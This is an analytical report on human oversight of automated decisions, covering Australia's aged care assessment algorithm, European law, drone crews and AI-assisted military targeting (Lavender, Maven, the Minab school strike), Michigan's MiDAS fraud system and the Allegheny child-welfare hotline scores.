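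Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* similarly criticises the lack of studies on how well integrated assessments predict the services people later use. It also argues that errors in the 11 questionnaires compound when the algorithm combines them, but this is less certain, because errors in separate measurements can partly cancel out. Researchers could find out which happens here only by following people after their assessments.

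### The Ombudsman and the bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, reported on the IAT on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find an adequate explanation of how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box".

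The investigation's criticism concerns the procedure and would stand even if most of the funding levels were right. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, both of which the government had accepted, at least in principle, in 2023. Recommendation 17.1 called for agencies that automate decisions to provide a clear route to review and plain-language explanations, and to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department could have published its own algorithm, though it could hardly have created such a body alone.

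In October 2025, before the IAT took effect, an official wrote in an internal email about recommendation 17.1 that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm, "as it is not a black box model". The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent experts recalculate a person's result. Until they can, an assessor who suspects a fault in the algorithm will find it hard to prove.

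In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The report recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests, but the department only "noted" the recommendation.

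Ruston's bill would give a similar power to assessors. It would also require decision notices to explain how the assessor's judgement affected the outcome, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a new assessment. The Senate passed it on 2 July 2026 with only Labor opposed. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, where it moved in August to end debate on the bill. By late November a Senate committee had issued an interim report calling for immediate legislation to restore the override. The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for premature admissions to hospitals and care homes, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

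The government has preferred smaller changes. Since June, delegates have been able to return an assessment to the assessor if they find errors. The government expects that from January 2027 delegates will also be able to refer exceptional cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then change the result. It has also announced an independent review of how the IAT sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

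### Laws that require a human decision

European regulators would not count someone who cannot change the result as a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidance from 2018, the regulators ruled out token gestures, such as having an employee sign every output, and required oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

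The EU's Court of Justice extended the protection to scores in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have had little protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank might not have known how it was calculated.

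The IAT makes the decision by this standard, because delegates have to accept the level it produces. It is less clear that the Dutch risk model would have met the standard. The model led officials to check a family, but they did not know the score when they decided the claim.

Even so, the GDPR might have permitted the Australian arrangement. Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Australia bound its delegates by law, so a European court would probably have asked whether a right to request a review within 28 days was a suitable safeguard. Unlike a bank, a government can write the law that authorises its automated decisions.

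Britain inherited Article 22 and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions if people can find out about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health information in an aged care assessment. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In the Australian system, the algorithm takes the decision after assessors have spent hours preparing for it.

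Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and services count as high-risk. These design duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAT's override button might partly meet the developer's duty, but the department would fail the requirement to give overseers authority, because it forbids assessors to use the button to overrule the result.

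The AI Act might not cover the IAT. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the department told a journalist that it was not aware of AI being used in these assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based". The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which describes much of the IAT but perhaps not its regression equations. Robodebt's averaging was also a rule written by people, so a law limited to AI would probably not have covered it.

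### Would an override be enough?

Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and doubts that such rules work. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, a claim that experiments can test. The rules also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who supposedly checks it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. Green would have agencies produce evidence that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, then submit it for public approval before adopting the system.

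Atkinson's defence of the delegate as a check and balance is a good example of what worries him, since the delegate cannot reject a result. His argument also counts against relying on Ruston's bill alone. If assessors could change funding levels, ministers might feel less pressure to find out whether the algorithm works. Yesil likewise warns that an override would not fix the scoring.

But Green's doubts about human judgement apply less here than to many other systems. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used may have little to add, but an aged care assessor has met the person and has notes that the algorithm never received. The assessor therefore has a real chance of catching some errors, though assessors could be too generous, or defer to the algorithm even when they need not.

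Green's alternative would have mattered most before the launch in November 2025, because the department would have needed evidence on whether the algorithm could work without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry had not examined that question. Liao reports that the government removed the override without consulting providers or consumer advocates.

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful about human overseers, provided the overseers have sufficient causal power over the system or its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit their role.

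Aged care assessors lack causal power over the funding level. They can correct an answer, but if every answer is right and the level still seems dangerous, they can only encourage the older person to ask for a review. More training or more time with each client would not change this.

Few operators of automated systems know more about the person affected than aged care assessors do, at least when the interview takes place in person. But assessors have known much less about how the algorithm turns answers into a level, which makes it hard to tell an unusual case from a fault that affects thousands. The information the department published in October may help if it is complete enough.

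Self-control is harder to assess from outside. Fatigue or time pressure can keep people from doing what they have decided to do, and the department acknowledged in its talking points that assessors were under a lot of pressure. If Parliament restored the override while the department kept monitoring its use through contracts, some assessors might hesitate to use it.

Whether assessors have fitting intentions depends on their role. If it is to describe the person accurately, as Atkinson said, an assessor who slants the answers to get the person more care has the wrong intentions, even if they act out of concern for that person. If the role includes protecting the person from a bad result, that concern is part of what makes the assessor useful. The assessors who have complained publicly seem to care about their clients, but they may not be typical.

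The route planned for January 2027 would create the missing power to change a result, but would give it to the System Governor, who heads the department and is much further from the older person than the assessor is. The assessor would first have to convince a delegate that the case was exceptional, and Egan reports that Rae expects this to apply to only a small number of people. The free-text notes could then influence a funding level for the first time, if the delegate and the System Governor read them. The department would also need to count how many cases delegates refer and how many results change, because its officials could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had objected.

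## Killing from a distance: drone crews and AI-assisted targeting

Aged care assessors meet the person they assess but cannot change the result. An intelligence officer who approves targets from a computer-generated list may have the opposite problem, with the authority to reject any entry but little knowledge of the person listed beyond a name, a score and a location. A drone crew may be on another continent from the man they kill, yet have watched him for days and know which children are his. In earlier wars, soldiers who killed from far away usually saw little of their victims, but with drones and targeting software, physical distance no longer indicates how much the people involved know about the victim.

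### What remoteness should do to a drone crew

Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that soldiers resist killing less the further they are from the enemy, so bomber crews find it easier than infantrymen with bayonets do. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, similarly warned that drone crews, who work through screens, might develop a "Playstation" mentality. Rutchick's experiment with the insect-killing machine also suggests that distance makes killing easier.

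A drone crew sees much more of its targets than a high-altitude bomber crew, which cannot see faces. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts in *Drones, Information Technology, and Distance* (2013) that fighting through a screen can hide the target's humanity, but argues that long surveillance can bring some of it back, because an operator who follows someone's daily routine starts to see a person with a family. The crew also often keeps the camera on the site after the missile lands and sees who collects the bodies, whereas a bomber pilot has already left.

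Christian Enemark considers the effect on the crew in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (2019). Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes to be wrong. A drone operator can suffer it without being in physical danger.

The closeness is one-sided, however. The operator watches silent, often grainy footage and cannot speak to the people in it. He may come to feel he knows the man on the screen and still be wrong about who the man is.

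### Are drone crews distressed by what they do?

If killing by video meant little to drone crews, few of them should be troubled by it. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of US Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed Air Force drone operators about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues surveyed Israeli operators, 78% of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* also includes a US Army study by Nelson and colleagues.

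| Study | People studied | Finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 drone pilots | 8.2% had any mental health diagnosis or counselling on record over about eight years | 6.0% of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 drone operators | 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD | 10% to 18% of personnel returning from deployment |
| Gal and colleagues | 41 drone operators | Average depression and anxiety scores were below the cut-offs for a diagnosis | The cut-offs only |
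| Nelson and colleagues | US Army drone operators | 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months | None given |

After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems, the difference between the two groups of pilots was no longer significant. But medical records probably miss many cases. Chappelle's team found that under 1% of drone operators had PTSD in their records, compared with 4.3% in the survey. Crew members have a reason to hide symptoms from a doctor who can stop them flying, and the Israeli operators may have been cautious too, since the researchers worked for the Israeli military.

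The review concludes that drone operators have PTSD about as often as certain combat troops, and sometimes more often. That seems too strong as a general claim. Even the Army figure, for which the review gives no confidence interval, is below the range that Chappelle's team cites for people returning from deployment. The studies do suggest that a minority of operators become ill, some with flashbacks of strike footage and guilt about bystanders.

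Distress among drone crews counts against the idea that screens turn killing into a game for everyone, but it is weaker evidence of moral concern than it looks. In surveys by Chappelle and his colleagues, crews often blamed their stress on long hours, shift work and understaffing. Someone can also care about the people on the screen without becoming ill. And distress often comes after the strike, too late to help the victim. To learn whether watching people restrains crews, researchers would need to know whether crews that had watched a target longer questioned or refused more strikes, and health surveys do not record this.

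### Uruzgan, February 2010

Drone crews can watch people for hours and still misread them, as happened before a strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles, suspecting that they were carrying Taliban fighters towards a US special forces team, but the passengers were civilians. *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011), by David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times, reconstructs the morning from the crew's recorded conversations.

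Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, helped the crew by watching the same video and sending typed messages. When the screeners reported at least one child, the drone's camera operator did not believe it and complained that they were quicker to report children than rifles. When the passengers stopped to pray, a crew member took this as a sign that they were Taliban, although most Afghans pray.

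The warning about children became weaker as it moved between teams. The pilot told the soldiers on the ground about two "possible" children. When asked whether this meant toddlers or teenagers, the crew settled on adolescents and was told that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Helicopters then fired on the convoy and stopped when their crews noticed women among the survivors. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

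The US Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew and faulted command posts that should have analysed the information. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior officers and disciplined two junior ones.

Hours of watching did not help because the crew had already decided what they were looking for. In their remarks they sound eager for the convoy to be hostile, which fits the distance explanation. But they also believed American soldiers were in danger, and a helicopter crew with the same belief might have been just as eager. The division of labour seems to have done more harm than the distance. The screeners, who had the strongest doubts, could not speak directly to the commander who authorised the strike, and he heard their doubts only after the drone crew had toned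 them down.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim.

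### From data to a strike

AI-assisted targeting is a process with several steps, and a mistake can enter at any of them:

1. **Data.** Software gathers satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and entries in older databases.
2. **Detection or scoring.** A model picks out an object, such as a missile launcher, or calculates how closely a person's recorded behaviour resembles that of known fighters.
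3. **Listing.** Objects or people above a chosen threshold become proposed targets. A lower threshold gives a longer list, usually with more mistakes on it.
4. **Approval.** Officers check the proposal, estimate how many civilians the strike might kill, and authorise or reject it.
5. **Strike.** A unit attacks. Software may already have recommended which unit and weapon to use.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts establish what the weapon hit.

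The US military's main system for AI-assisted targeting, Palantir's Maven Smart System, covers much of the process. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven combines data into a single picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggests how that unit should attack.

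The person at the fourth step may see much less of a target than a drone crew does. The list can also act as what Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer" between the officer and the choice of target.

### What officers said about Lavender

The most detailed testimony about this kind of approval comes from Israel. In April 2024 the online magazine +972 published *'Lavender'*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak the system had listed up to 37,000 people.

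The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found the system about 90% accurate. They often spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Other software alerted them when the man had gone home, and they bombed him there. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

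The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system to check the testimony, which comes from six anonymous people, though they had little obvious reason to incriminate themselves.

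If the officers' figures are right and apply to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection to the armed groups. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A check that only confirmed the target's sex would have caught women listed by mistake, but not men. Even without automation bias, the officers would have had almost no information they could use to correct the machine's errors.

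The limits on civilian deaths could have mattered far more than Lavender's errors. In a hypothetical batch of 100 names, a 10% error rate means ten mistaken targets. Even if Lavender had identified all 100 correctly, a limit of 15 civilians per strike would have permitted up to 1,500 other deaths. That figure is a maximum, not an estimate of how many people died.

These calculations depend on testimony that Israel disputes, and the figures may not all describe the same period. The number listed also differs from the number attacked. Some officers said the army changed its definition of a fighter over time, which would change the error rate even if the software stayed the same.

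One of the officers told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is rare direct testimony that a machine can weaken an operator's reluctance to kill. The officer also thought this coldness improved the machine's choices.

### The school in Minab

The largest known test of AI-assisted targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab was hit on the first day.

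The attack killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, cited in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures. In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This would rule out a stray missile, but whoever chose the building may not have known it was a school. The White House and State Department rejected the findings.

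The US military's inquiry reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A general from outside Central Command, which runs the war, submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

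Their accounts agree most closely about the outdated data. According to Just Security, the school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base but was separated from it between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not communicate with each other.

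The military had another chance to catch the mistake besides the missing note. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

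### Machine error, old data and permissive rules

It is less clear whether AI made a mistake of its own at Minab. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports this, reporting that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas former military leaders said planners would have selected the Minab base in advance. The New York Times (2026) adds that Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, identified points of interest for intelligence officers and did not directly create targets.

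Later reports describe a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026) also summarises Bloomberg's investigation, under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but his text lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes that investigators found, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

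These accounts could both be true. Human planners could have put the building in a database years ago, and Maven could have recommended it in 2026 because it was listed there. The software would then have worked as designed on a false record, much as Robodebt's software correctly averaged incomes that nobody should have averaged. A more accurate model would not have prevented the error unless it also checked the record against recent images.

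Permissive rules are a separate cause. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of people and places that forces could attack. In 2025 the administration also ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. The cuts are more likely to have contributed by removing people who might have noticed that the target was a school, since there is no sign that any rule allowed an attack on a known school.

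Devitt (2022), in a chapter on responsibility for civilian deaths, uses the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between three kinds of civilian death. Some are genuine accidents. Others are systemic, resulting from an organisation's procedures and training. Others are foreseeable under the rules, and commanders accept them as a military necessity. Crawford argues that militaries tend to present systemic deaths as accidents. If Cohen's sources are right, the deaths at Minab were systemic, because the organisation had warnings and routinely overrode them. The civilian deaths that Israeli officers say their army permitted would be foreseeable.

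When there are 1,000 targets in a day, each may still have received more than a minute or so of attention, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September. Commanders still choose the pace of a campaign, even when software makes a fast one possible.

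Ignorance explains part of the failure without moral distance, because even an officer indifferent to Iranian children would have had practical reasons to remove a school from a list of naval targets. The decision to bypass the warnings is harder to explain by ignorance. Commanders knew that some of the information was unreliable and accepted the risk to people they would never see. They might have taken more care if those people had been American, which would suggest that moral distance played a part. But they were also in a hurry to supply targets for the opening of a war, and haste explains the decision just as well.

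### Might the machines make fewer mistakes?

Frightened, tired and vengeful soldiers kill civilians too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a machine does not need to shoot first to save itself and does not act out of revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

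In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, made the kind of mistake he had in mind when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The people on the airliner might have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

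AI could also help to protect civilians by warning an officer that an image is out of date or that a building now has a playground. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, has studied such uses. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that only copies existing military tasks can make that type of error faster, he said, and militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. Devitt argues that a system will be worse at recognising what it should protect, such as hospitals and schools, if engineers spend most of their time training it to recognise military targets.

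There is little evidence so far that these systems have reduced civilian deaths. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Models have improved greatly since then, and a system less accurate than an analyst can still be valuable if it finds things the analyst would miss and someone checks them. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His headline cites a rise in civilian deaths, but the number and type of strikes also affect the toll, so the rise does not show that Maven caused it.

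A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without AI assistance, but the US military does not seem to keep the records. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, investigated a US airstrike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, which appears to be the first such admission about an AI-assisted strike. Yet a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI.

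The assessment after Minab was also incomplete. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the usual damage review took less than a week, but by early July commanders had not ordered the third, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. An official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it. Meanwhile, Central Command let investigators interview only a handful of officers, although it was still launching strikes and others might have learned from the interviews. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes could catch another outdated entry if commanders do not bypass the new warnings too.

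### Human judgement in US policy and at the UN

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and for how long to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before use.

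Software that proposes targets for a person to approve does not need this special review. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes. If so, the strike met the most common idea of human control, as would a 20-second check of a name on a list. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, sets a higher standard, under which people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does. Longo warns that operators can keep formal responsibility after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds would fail this standard even with full authority to reject the target.

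Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. A group of government experts has been working on a text, but governments disagree about whether it should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The talks mainly concern weapons that can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Maven, and Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, leave approval to a person. The new rules may not apply to either system unless the experts also define how much that person must know and how much time the person must have to decide.

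## How often human reviewers catch a system's errors

An intelligence officer with 20 seconds for each name and an aged care assessor who cannot change the result may both let an error through. A simple model separates these failures:

Share of errors caught = share of decisions reviewed × chance that the reviewer recognises an error × chance that the reviewer can and does act on it

Suppose software makes 20,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong.

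| Situation | Reviewed | Recognised | Acted on | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors are high | 100% | 80% | 90% | 720 |
| Staff review few decisions | 5% | 80% | 90% | 36 |
| Errors are hard to recognise | 100% | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| Reviewers can rarely act | 100% | 80% | 5% | 40 |
| All three factors are middling | 70% | 70% | 70% | 343 |

When one factor is weak, more than 95% of the errors get past reviewers, and improving the other two hardly helps. For example, if reviewers can rarely act, training them to recognize 100% of errors instead of 80% helps them catch only ten more. Even when all three factors are 70%, about two thirds of the errors get past.

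In the model, staff pick decisions for review at random, but an agency can do better by picking those most likely to be wrong. The factors are also independent in the model, although a reviewer who has learned that objections change nothing may stop looking for errors. The model also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewers who caught 720 errors wrongly changed 10% of the 19,000 correct decisions, they would create 1,900 new errors.

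### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify claimants who had committed fraud. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the software classed this as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional. The software could not establish intent, but the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

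The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

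Early in the review, the agency had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings, a higher rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The share of the computer's errors that investigators caught can't be calculated from the reversal rates, because the review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and so left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 cases sent to investigators were wrong, as in the computer-only group, and that investigators never cleared a guilty person. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have caught 732 of the 850 errors, or 86%. But if only 44% of the cases sent to them were wrong from the start, they could have approved every one and caught no errors.

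The referred cases may well have been different, for instance because the claimant had replied or the evidence was more complicated. Staff involvement could also mean very little, because staff applied the same "logic trees" as the software when they decided a case, including the rule that no reply meant fraud. An examiner opened Cahoo's case, and a year later the agency found her guilty because she had not answered a questionnaire that she says she never noticed. An agency witness said that an examiner had also decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But her case records showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside stages that followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

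In most of the reversed fraud cases, according to Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an interim stage of the review of cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter to show that someone had worked while claiming, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain. As under Robodebt, staff involvement did not prevent an error that was part of the rules.

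Some evidence suggests that the agency's staff showed moral restraint before MiDAS. CSG, a consultancy advising the agency, reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant", and recommended changing this culture. CSG also recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, but only examiners who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

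The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024). The ban guarantees that somebody looks at the case, which raises the first factor in the model, but not the second if that person works through the same logic tree.

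### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at catching a faulty system's errors. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

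For some time, a glitch caused database searches to return zeros instead of information, so the calculation could miss part of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

| Calls | Share investigated |
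|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The workers were good at noticing when the software had underestimated a family's risk. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw. They also seem to have chosen the right calls to investigate. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

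Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 57% of the families labelled mandatory by mistake. They dropped the other 43%, but they also dropped 34% of all calls with this label, so a large part of the 43% reflects a general willingness to disagree with the software. At lower scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. This may have been reasonable caution, since missing an abused child is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit, but an unnecessary visit can also harm the family.

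Call workers could correct the effect of a wrong score without realising it was wrong. Someone who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have made the same decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the glitch if the software had displayed the data behind each score, which suggests that workers corrected many cases without learning of the fault those cases shared.

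The researchers credit the result partly to the workers' access to the original records and their experience making decisions without a score. Neither involves closer contact with the family; the workers speak by telephone to the person reporting a concern. Workers hired after 2016 never learned to do the job without the software, so they may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

### Do officials trust machines too much?

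Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

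The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also tested for selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, such as a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but this effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the expert or the algorithm.

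The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants even before the scandal, or may have guessed what the experiment was about.

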